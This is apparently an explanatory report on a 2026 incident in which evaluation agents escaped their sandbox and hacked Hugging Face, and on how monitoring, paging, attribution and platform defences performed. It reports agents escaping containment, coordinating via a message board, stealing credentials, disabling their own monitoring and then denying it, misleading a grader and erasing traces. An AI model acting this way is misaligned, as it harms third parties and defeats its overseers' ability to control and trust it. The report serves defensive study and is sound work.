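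On June 27 a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see which accept a certain kind of connection. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They worked out that the agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network, but this may have looked routine because a hacking test produces scans and attacks all day. The agents had also gained administrator access to the mirror on June 26, which the responders seem not to have discovered until July 5.

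The July 5 alert followed the mirror's outage. Responders now knew that someone had taken over a shared service, but cyber evaluations resumed two days later, once they had repaired it. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, a security specialist on the firm's faculty, who calls the lack of extra monitoring after this point "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's repairs were a normal response to a software flaw, but they didn't deal with the agents, which were likely to look for another flaw.

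The fourth alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, was for unusual use of accounts connected to the mirror. Responders linked it to ExploitGym only later and began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read OpenAI's store of passwords and keys (14:43), took over a machine underneath their container (15:59) and created a new administrator account (16:48). Responders could have prevented much of that day's damage by acting on the alert quickly.

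OpenAI doesn't say who had the authority to stop an evaluation at any of these points, but it plans to define who decides on a pause or shutdown. It also says that agents' behaviour didn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. METR and Redwood Research reviewed only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, so they didn't check OpenAI's account of the May and June warnings.

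Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems to have been the bigger problem before July 8, since staff had noticed the board, the internet access and the damage to the mirror. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### What each kind of monitoring can see

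Network logs record which machines connect to each other, and identity logs record which accounts log in and what they do. The alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from this kind of data. An agent can hardly attack another system without leaving some trace in these logs. But the logs are less useful when an agent misuses a service it has permission to use. For example, leaving a note in a package mirror can look like ordinary use of the mirror.

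Sensors on the host machine record which programs start and which gain new rights. They can reveal an agent breaking out of its container even if it never contacts another machine. OpenAI is adding more of these sensors. An agent that takes over the host may be able to interfere with them, so the tester should send the sensor data straight to a separate system.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires, such as decoys that a legitimate run would not need to access. Epoch AI's planted endpoint worked this way in October.

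Chain-of-thought monitoring uses a second AI model to read an agent's written reasoning along with its actions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often state plainly that they intend to cheat, so a monitor may catch a plan before the agent carries it out. The monitor can also help distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on something else, which is difficult from network traffic alone.

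OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in the cyber evaluations where the July incident began. It had used them mainly on internal coding agents. The July agents would probably have been easy to monitor. Some tried to mislead the automated grader, but they discussed this openly in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI found changed the records that its monitors use.

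Logs, sensors and chain-of-thought monitors usually lead to an alert, while a review of tool calls can prevent an action. In OpenAI's auto-review, another model examines any command that needs extra permissions before it runs, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI tested auto-review on a set of runs from the July incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions it would have flagged too. An evaluation with thousands of agents has no user to confirm commands, so the tester has to decide in advance what happens to a doubtful one.

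A monitor can flag only the runs it examines. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its traffic, including the traffic in which its cyber evaluation incidents occurred. If the sample consisted of whole runs picked at random, the chance that it included any of the six runs with break-ins was about 1%. METR and Redwood found that between May and July, about 10% of the internal coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may also have gone unread.

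### Paging and shutdown

OpenAI set new rules after the attack. When a monitor finds something concerning, the system should notify security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

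On June 27 the evaluation continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert would stop it unless they had good evidence that nothing was wrong. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and on tools to stop all workloads of a certain type, such as every run of one evaluation. Stopping a whole evaluation is especially useful when agents cooperate, because if only one agent is stopped, the others can still use whatever it has shared.

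If notification and review each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes between the discovery of a problem and the pause. That could have been fast enough to prevent most of the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took more than 11 hours to get from stealing the first production credentials to running the first command on a worker. It would have been too slow for Anthropic's PyPI incident, in which 15 systems downloaded and ran a malicious package in about an hour.

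The rules had an early test on September 20, when an agent in a training run reached an outside service. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. It is unclear why nobody stopped it sooner, as the 30-minute rule seems to require. Testers should regularly test their shutdown systems on harmless runs, since a fault like this may otherwise stay hidden until an emergency.

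Round-the-clock paging may also cover less than OpenAI's August report suggests. According to Diario TI, as of late October OpenAI's alerts went to people only during working hours, except in frontier training. June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, and the July 19 alert came just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. If the restriction applies to evaluations, an attack like the one in July could run for a day or more before anyone looked at the alert.

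Whether anyone is paged also depends on the severity rating assigned to the problem. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened its internal monitoring and that one then denied it. There were two such cases, both during ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither received the highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and that neither run stopped automatically.

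An attempt to weaken monitoring should get a high rating in any setting because it can prevent later alerts. OpenAI has since told its auto-review system to block such attempts. The company also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short.

### Would the new monitor have caught the July attack?

OpenAI said in August that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

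This is plausible, given how openly the July agents reasoned and how quickly the monitor caught the September escape. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after studying the July attack, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be.

It isn't clear which event OpenAI counted as the escape in the replay. OpenAI's timeline shows an agent online at 00:06 UTC on July 8, more than 76 hours before a Hugging Face worker revealed production credentials. A warning of just over 30 hours suggests OpenAI measured from a later event, perhaps when agents took control of their virtual machines on July 9. In that case, agents would have had internet access for more than a day by the time of the alert and would already have broken into the Modal customer's container.

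Also, an alert would have helped only if people acted on it. OpenAI's staff knew about the message board on June 27 and let the evaluation continue. The replay can show when the system would have paged someone, but not whether that person would have stopped the runs.

### False alarms and automatic stopping

Suppose a tester launches 20,000 runs, of which 20 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 19 dangerous runs and about 200 harmless ones, so even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

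The monitor flags 19 of the 20 dangerous runs. It also flags about 200 of the 19,980 harmless runs, so only about 9% of its alerts are for dangerous runs. If staff spend half an hour on each of the 219 alerts, they need about 110 hours in total. For a two-day evaluation, the tester would need three people reviewing alerts at all times.

The tester could instead let the monitor stop every run it flags. This would interrupt 1% of the harmless runs, which is a minor problem in a test like ExploitGym because the tester can repeat them. But if the monitor tends to flag the most persistent or inventive agents, stopping their runs could make the model look less capable than it is. Automatic stopping is more disruptive in a large training run, where a single false alarm could halt the whole run.

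OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that a flag means an agent's actions need review but doesn't prove that the agent disobeyed its instructions. A tester can therefore pause a flagged run and save its state, so the run can resume if the alert was false.

A second check can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first layer uses activation probes, small programs that detect suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms. It also sends on a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag, in case they missed something.

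In the second layer, an AI reviewer examines the agent's recent reasoning and actions. Frontier training runs go straight to this layer, where the reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. An agent may work for a long time between those points, so OpenAI is moving toward checks at most 30 minutes apart. If the reviewer finds a problem, an investigating agent reads the full record and the purpose of the evaluation. For sensitive workloads, the last layer compares the record with network logs before the system decides whether to alert a person.

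In the hypothetical example, suppose a second check keeps 90% of the genuine alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones:

| Hypothetical result for 20,000 runs | First check only | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs flagged | 19 | 17 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 200 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are genuine | 9% | 63% |
| Dangerous runs missed | 1 | 3 |

People can now review the alerts properly, but three dangerous runs get through instead of one. If the 20 agents are working together, missing a few of them matters less, because one confirmed alert can justify stopping the whole evaluation. Even a monitor that caught only 10% of dangerous runs would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of the 20, if its misses were independent. They might not be, since agents built on the same model may all be hard to catch for the same reason.

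Automatic stopping works best for events that almost never occur in a harmless run, such as a successful outside connection from a sandbox that should be offline. More ambiguous signs, such as an agent considering a forbidden approach in its reasoning, need a second check or review by a person. IANS advises companies to decide in advance which kinds of scanning, credential use and unauthorised access count as an incident, and to isolate the agent before they investigate. Under such a rule, the scan on June 27 could have stopped the evaluation two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. IANS also recommends comparing activity across runs, because one agent's behaviour may look harmless until someone sees what the others are doing.

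### When reasoning becomes hard to read

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that plans to cheat is more monitorable if it writes the plan down.

Training can make a model harder to monitor. In its 2025 study, OpenAI found that penalising a model for thinking about cheating didn't stop most of the cheating and taught the model to hide its intent. It therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes monitorability as promising but fragile. If a developer uses alerts to train a model not to set off the monitor, the alerts may stop while the behaviour continues. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against the monitor that looks for reward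 hacking in its training data, according to Diario TI.

Developers and some of their readers disagree about how much testing a monitor needs. In an online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, which describes an earlier OpenAI monitor, a reader objected that catching everything employees had reported was a low bar, and asked how the monitor would handle deliberate evasion. Someone apparently from OpenAI replied that a model would first have to plan the evasion in its reasoning, where the monitor should detect it.

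That argument works only while the reasoning stays readable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Good results with an older model may not carry over, so testers have to measure monitorability again for each new one.

Rare misbehaviour is difficult to rule out even when a model's reasoning is readable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear, so a period without alerts is weak evidence of safety. Network logs and host sensors don't depend on what a model writes, so they would still work if its reasoning became unreadable, but they often can't detect an attack until the agent has started it.

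## What can a hosting platform do to protect itself?

A hosting platform can't read an agent's reasoning or end its run. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to OpenAI's test, couldn't see the sandbox, and didn't learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after it cut them off, so it had to defend itself as it would against any other intruder.

### Why uploads are dangerous

Hugging Face stores datasets and also runs workers that open and process them, for example to show visitors the first few rows. Some datasets come with their own loading code or with settings that the workers have to interpret, so a stranger's upload can influence what the platform's machines do.

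Chizhik (2026) writes in *Hugging Face Hacked* that the two flaws letting the agents run code on workers were in convenience features. Chizhik argues that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls they would use for a CI runner, a machine that automatically tests code whenever a programmer submits a change. Companies expect a CI runner to run code they haven't checked, so they have good reason to isolate it. They can more easily forget to isolate a machine that seems only to read data.

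Hugging Face slightly overstates when it describes AI platforms as uniquely exposed at this point. Any site that converts uploaded documents or videos takes a similar risk, though few such sites accept files that contain their own code.

### How one user's token endangers everyone

In July, exposed tokens endangered the whole platform as well as their owners, whose files a stranger could read or change. The agents needed an account to upload a dataset and apparently couldn't open one, but the 14 exposed tokens let them use other people's accounts.

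By July 12, according to OpenAI, the agents had also stolen keys that Hugging Face used to sign tokens. They made their own token and used it to download the 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's private storage, which didn't require any mistake by the user.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's machines and accounts constantly produce security records, and most unusual events in them are harmless. The company uses a language model to pick out the events that deserve attention. A combination of several signals revealed the break-in. For example, a new container might be routine maintenance, and a login from an unfamiliar machine might come from a travelling employee, but the two together are more suspicious.

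The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs that an intruder is an AI agent, including many actions at once, repeated actions, invented details in logs, and routes a human attacker would be unlikely to take. A platform could look for these signs, though a more capable agent may repeat itself less and invent fewer details.

The method worked, but not quickly enough to prevent serious damage. The agents got their first production credentials early on a Saturday and kept their access until Monday. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so it is unclear whether the delay was in detecting the agents or in responding to them. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekends were a weak point. Paging staff on Saturday afternoon,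 when an agent first ran a command on a worker, would have given them several hours before the agents took full control of a production machine.

### Repairs

Closing the two flaws kept the agents from returning the same way. Hugging Face also rebuilt the compromised machines, because an intruder with full control of a machine can leave hidden ways back in.

Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution. According to OpenAI, on July 20 it found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored at an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

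The company also introduced stricter admission controls, which are rules that a cluster applies before it starts a new container. Such a rule can block any container configured to access the underlying machine, as at least one of the agents' containers was on July 12. Hugging Face doesn't describe its new rules, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have blocked that container. An intruder with enough administrator rights might also change the rules.

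Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons are older than AI: isolate whatever runs code, limit permissions and keep credentials short-lived. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that basic security alone can't stop autonomous agents. Events at Hugging Face partly support both views. Narrow, temporary credentials stopped one agent, but hundreds were searching, and others found credentials with broader access. Ordinary precautions work against agents, but a platform has to apply them almost everywhere.

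### Why commercial models refused to help

After the break-in, Hugging Face wanted AI models to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 of their actions. It first tried commercial models over the internet. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

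The analysis required sending the models real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems.

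CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to rein in the attack. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) more accurately describes the model as part of a review after the security team had contained the intrusion. The refusals therefore didn't give the agents more time inside. They could still have been harmful, because a company can't be sure it has cancelled every stolen credential until it knows which ones the intruder took. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost.

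There is a good case for such refusals. A model that explains how an attack worked also helps someone who wants to repeat it, and CNA reports that attackers in recent breaches tricked models by claiming to do defensive work. The ExploitGym tests of GPT-5.5 also showed that the filters have a large effect. Hugging Face itself says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

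Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". Hugging Face made the same complaint on July 16. It guessed then that the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a commercial one with bypassed safeguards, but OpenAI had switched the filters off itself.

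Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue wants all defenders to have powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones. He has a commercial interest in this because his company distributes open models, and unrestricted models would also help attackers. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, would keep the safeguards but give vetted users more access. Kothari's approach seems better because an attack log looks the same whoever sends it, so a provider can filter requests correctly only if it knows something about the sender.

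### Trusted access since July

OpenAI already had a scheme of this kind, called Trusted Access for Cyber. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) reports that in April OpenAI was extending the program from selected partners to vetted government bodies at every level. Hugging Face joined only after the attack, when OpenAI announced that it had brought the company in.

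In August, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was offering most defenders Daybreak Blue, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that has weaker cyber safeguards and supports malware analysis and incident response. A second version, Daybreak Red, is for more advanced attack testing. A platform without its own specialists can also hire an OpenAI partner company that uses these models to help customers after an attack.

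Anthropic expanded its own scheme in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident investigation and malware analysis, the kind of work Anthropic's models had refused in July. Anthropic says individual researchers can apply for it. The next tier adds authorised attack testing, and the highest is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids.

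Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under these safeguards, with five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking challenges:

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The 46 blocked attempts came from a test in which the model was told to carry out attacks, which the Defense Access tier isn't meant to allow, so they don't show that the tier would fail an investigator. But an investigator's log contains many of the same kinds of commands. A more useful test for a platform would measure how often the filters block the analysis of a real attack.

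A platform has to apply for Defense Access before it needs help, because Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days and the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half days. The scheme generally requires Anthropic to keep users' data so that it can check for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the data in their own cloud accounts. Until then, a platform may have to send Anthropic logs that contain working credentials.

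Access to a commercial model can also disappear. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them and the company couldn't screen users by nationality. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. That option could also be lost, since Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering banning open models.

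### Finding exposed tokens and limiting what they can do

The 14 tokens were in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. A platform can recognize its own tokens and check whether they still work, so it can search public files for them and cancel any it finds. Canceling tokens would break some users' programs, but it would do those users less harm than leaving their accounts open to strangers.

A platform can't search everywhere, though, because users also post tokens on other websites. The search also has to be fast. Less than a day passed between the discovery of the 14 tokens and the theft of the first production credentials.

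Narrower token permissions would only partly protect a platform. If only one exposed token in ten allowed uploads, someone who found 14 unrelated tokens would still have a 77% chance (1 − 0.9^14) of holding at least one that did. Limiting each token to a single dataset would protect the owner's other files, but an intruder could still put something malicious in that dataset, and the platform's workers would process it.

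### Isolating the workers

Processing uploads safely matters more than any rule about tokens. The platform could process each upload in its own small virtual machine, without production credentials or unrestricted internet access, then delete the machine. An attacker who took over the machine with a malicious dataset would gain little.

The worker still has to fetch the file and return a result, and the service it uses for this could become an indirect path, as OpenAI's package mirror did. The platform also has to treat whatever the worker returns as untrusted. Giving every upload a fresh machine takes time and computing power, and the platform handles a great many uploads.

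### Protecting benchmark answers

Benchmark designers can make their solutions private or require approval from anyone who wants to see them. This stops casual copying and keeps answers out of the public data that developers use to train models. But an agent holding an approved researcher's token would get the same access as the researcher, and private storage is only as secure as the platform. The agents got the private CyberGym file with a token they had signed themselves, so a stricter list of approved users wouldn't have kept them out.

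A designer could encrypt the solutions before uploading them and keep the key elsewhere, so an intruder would get only an unreadable file. But every tester who needed the solutions would also need the key, and a tester who stored it where their agents could reach it would undo the protection. Encrypting the solutions also wouldn't remove every reason to attack, if METR is right that most of the July agents wanted to learn how the test would score them.

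### A contact route for evaluators

Hugging Face and Modal both publish an email address for reporting security problems. A platform could also give AI testers a direct line to staff who can act at any hour. A tester that noticed its agents on the platform could then tell staff which accounts and addresses they were using. Direct contact helped Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, which moved the tests to a local copy of Epoch's website once they were in touch.

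A contact line between the platform and the tester is useful only if the tester knows what its agents are doing, which OpenAI didn't during the July attack. A line for the agents is no substitute, since agents that wrote to Epoch's hotline used it partly to pose as staff. A platform also shouldn't wait for a tester's confirmation before cutting off an intruder, because a human attacker could claim to be running an evaluation.

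### Modal's platform and its customer's container

Modal says nobody broke into its platform. According to its note on the incident, the customer had designed the open application to run code from anyone on the internet, and the agent stayed inside that customer's container. Hugging Face later amended its timeline to clarify that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised.

Press reports made this distinction less clearly. Business Standard's *OpenAI's AI agents compromised a customer at second tech firm Modal* says the agent broke into a sandbox that Modal "was running for a customer". Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who identified Modal as one of the four services where OpenAI says its agents entered accounts.

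Modal is right that its isolation between customers held. That isolation protects Modal and its other customers, but it doesn't protect anyone an intruder attacks from inside a container, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face couldn't claim that its own isolation held during the break-in, because the workers that processed the malicious datasets contained Hugging Face's credentials.

It is debatable whether Modal should have prevented this use of the container. Modal can't easily tell whether a customer left an application open by mistake, and some customers want the public to use theirs. Modal also says that access without a login is never the default. It advises customers with public applications to restrict outgoing traffic to what they need, but it doesn't say that this restriction is the default. Restricting outgoing traffic by default for any application without a login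 would inconvenience some customers, but it would make a forgotten container much less useful for attacking someone else.

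## How is an incident traced to its cause and full extent?

Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13, 2026 without knowing who had sent them. It found out a week later, but in late September outside researchers were still discovering new details of what the agents had done. An investigator has to establish who operated the agents, which model and run took each action, what the agents touched, and what caused the incident. Each of these needs different evidence, and no single party holds all of it.

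| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who operated the agents? | Network addresses, hostnames and accounts, checked against the operator's own records | The victim has traces, but often only the operator can confirm them |
| Which model and run? | Transcripts, and records of which runs started when | The operator, and the developer that serves the model |
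| What did they touch? | Logs of the affected systems, and copies of stolen files | The victims, and any services the agents passed through |
| What caused it? | Configuration records, the agents' reasoning, training data and repeat experiments | The operator and the victim each have part |

### Linking the attack to OpenAI

On July 16, Hugging Face could not identify its intruder. It had seen many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and it thought the agents ran on a harness built for security research, but it didn't know which model they used. Network addresses and user accounts were little help, because much of the traffic came through the Modal customer's container and public websites, and the accounts belonged to other people whose tokens the agents had found.

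According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI already had better evidence than Hugging Face did, including transcripts of the attack, but it hadn't connected its own evaluation to the news.

The alert of July 19 led OpenAI's responders to a file that agents had used against the package mirror, and from there to a single account at Organization 1, the file-storage service. The files they preserved from this account included credentials for Hugging Face. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials cancelled. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that OpenAI then realised both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its own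 investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package mirror and the same Organization 1 account.

The matching credentials are strong evidence that the two cases were connected. Long random keys don't match by chance, so the files in the Organization 1 account almost certainly included material from the Hugging Face break-in. But the keys don't show who put them in the account. The agents had left other stolen files in public repositories, so someone else could in principle have obtained the same keys. OpenAI says only that the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

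The hostname is the only one of the three matches that points to a particular operator. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use the name of a machine inside OpenAI. But anyone can copy a name, and an outsider who had broken into the mirror could have left the same trace. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face found the hostname, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face could have identified a suspect sooner.

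The Organization 1 account is the weakest match by itself. Its login was in a public archive of pasted text, so different intruders could have used it independently.

The three matches are much stronger evidence together, because an unrelated attacker would have needed the stolen keys, the hostname and the same storage account. A human intruder who had broken into both companies could still have produced all three. OpenAI could rule that out with its own records, which tied the activity to ExploitGym runs and contained the agents' commands and reasoning. Hugging Face had no access to those records, so it couldn't have completed the attribution alone.

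### Telling the agents apart

About 700 agents took part in the attack, but Hugging Face's timeline, as Schneier quotes it, describes them as one "agent". The mistake is understandable because the agents shared credentials, tools and an outside base.

OpenAI could match actions to models because it had the transcripts. Its other records were less useful for this. Until July 6, for example, many runs logged in to the package mirror with the same credential, so a login didn't identify a run.

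On the message board, agents went by names they had chosen. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase in one of the agents' projects, and learned that it was a name only on its third visit to OpenAI. Two agents with the same task used versions of that name. One started the board, and the other, which arrived about ten hours later, assigned work to hundreds of agents. An investigator who confused the two would have misjudged who organised the attack.

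Finding every running copy of the models also took longer than identifying the models. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using the family of internal research models. On July 29 it found and stopped one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion mainly from logs the agents had left in the Modal customer's container. Its staff retrieved the logs while stopping the intrusion, worked out which commands the agents had run, and compared them with records from Hugging Face's workers and other systems. The final count was 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, which Hugging Face's replay of the attack arranges into nine phases.

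Investigators need to compare the agents' logs with the platform's records because the logs mainly show what the agents tried, while the platform's records can show whether it worked. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still got into one stored object that held 136 keys. That access did more damage than all the denied operations, though it would add little to a count of the agents' actions.

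Hugging Face also said it had separated real effects from decoys, but its July 16 disclosure doesn't describe any decoys. OpenAI, which could read the agents' reasoning, later found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. Some of the apparent decoys may therefore have been failed or repeated work.

The agents had encrypted much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest after it reproduced the agents' encryption key. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by the simple search, most of the stolen credentials would have kept working.

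Showing that something didn't happen takes separate evidence. Hugging Face used network records to rule out a bulk copy of its internal database, and checked its published packages against their expected digital fingerprints. Such findings cover only what the company examined. For example, noze says the review found no unauthorised branches in its code, while OpenAI reports that agents made one in a private repository and that it was later deleted. Dubach's narrower statement, that no unauthorised change shipped, is consistent with both accounts.

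The two companies' timelines also differ on when agents first ran commands with full control inside the Modal customer's container. Hugging Face's records show this happening at 04:01 UTC on July 9, while OpenAI's first confirmed case is at 11:34. The earlier time is probably more accurate, because OpenAI gives only the first case it could confirm. The start time in an incident report is often just the time of the earliest surviving record.

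Labels can mislead investigators too. The application in the container was called CyberGym, which could have made the benchmark's designers look responsible. On July 30, Hugging Face clarified that an unknown third party had set it up, with a feature the original CyberGym doesn't have.

### Why the full extent is uncertain

No record covers the whole attack. The files SC Media described come from less than nine hours of it. METR's main dataset leaves out some smaller message boards, and METR had to reconstruct many of the times.

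Short-lived machines make an incident harder to trace because anything stored only inside a sandbox is usually lost when it shuts down. Investigators then depend on the data it sent elsewhere. At OpenAI, even a container reset could remove recent activity from a run's transcript.

The extent of an incident is hard to measure when agents repeat one another's work. The stolen 731-megabyte CyberGym file was downloaded first to the Modal customer's container and a few hours later to OpenAI's own environment, which left two places to clean up. Several agents also reproduced the first attack on a Hugging Face worker. An investigator who treats such repeats as one event could miss another affected machine or stolen credential.

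METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The alterations all appeared to be small tests, and METR may have missed others. OpenAI's finding that no tampering reached its monitors' records could still be true if those records are separate from the transcripts METR read, but the two reports don't resolve this. METR saw no sign that the agents were interested in altering their written reasoning. A transcript from July is therefore better evidence of what an agent was trying to do than of what its commands did, unless the system it attacked has a matching record.

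Later discoveries can also widen the known extent of an incident. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which outside researchers published on September 25, reconstructs part of the attack from public traces. It reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's Slack, the company's internal messaging service, for information about their evaluation. OpenAI's report a month earlier had mentioned access to the messaging platform but no searches. The companies' internal logs would be the best check on this finding, since the researchers relied on public information. The public record may also be incomplete, because the researchers say the agents tried to remove traces of their work.

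Public evidence had similar limits in a separate case. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (*Rogue Agents Investigation*, 2026) spent 48 hours looking into reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. They found that agents had entered staging environments (test versions of websites or software) and had probed sites including those of two US government agencies and the Mayo Clinic. But some records were erased or inaccessible, so the researchers couldn't rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data. Site owners may destroy evidence unknowingly when they clean up after agents. Part of the evidence in this case was a wiki post that an administrator had deleted and someone else had preserved.

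### Working from transcripts, or from a victim's logs

Anthropic, by contrast, had the transcripts and knew which models it had run, but it didn't know that its agents had attacked anyone until it searched its past runs. The victims it reached hadn't noticed the attacks either, so an investigation that depended on victims' reports might never have begun.

A search like this is more likely to miss isolated incidents. Suppose it has an 80% chance of catching each run that led to a break-in, independent of the others. It would almost certainly identify an organisation that agents had attacked in four runs, because the chance of missing all four is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. But it would miss one in five organisations attacked in only one run. Two of Anthropic's three incidents involved only one run each, so the search could have missed others like them.

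A search can also find nothing because it was not thorough enough. In a security update on August 31, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It called the scan a first step and promised a more detailed update.

OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after July and says hindsight made it better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. Developers should therefore repeat old searches when they learn about a new kind of misconduct, since reviewers who have read the July transcripts may see problems in a run that looked harmless in May.

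In October, Epoch AI could watch the agents on its website as they worked, but it didn't know who had sent them until Trajectory Labs got in touch, and it couldn't confirm which model they used. A web request doesn't normally identify the model behind it, and these agents were lying about who they were.

Trajectory's statement that the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon is still credible, since Trajectory launched the runs and had little reason to misidentify the model. Google could probably check the statement against its own records, because the protections in the model's public interface were reportedly on. Epoch couldn't check it from the requests alone.

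### Establishing a cause

A technical cause is often the easiest to prove. noze reports that one stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several Hugging Face clusters because someone had set up its account incorrectly. An engineer can confirm this by correcting the setting and checking that the same access no longer works. noze also reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected the alerts or treated them as serious enough. That helps explain why the agents stayed inside for so long, but not how they got in.

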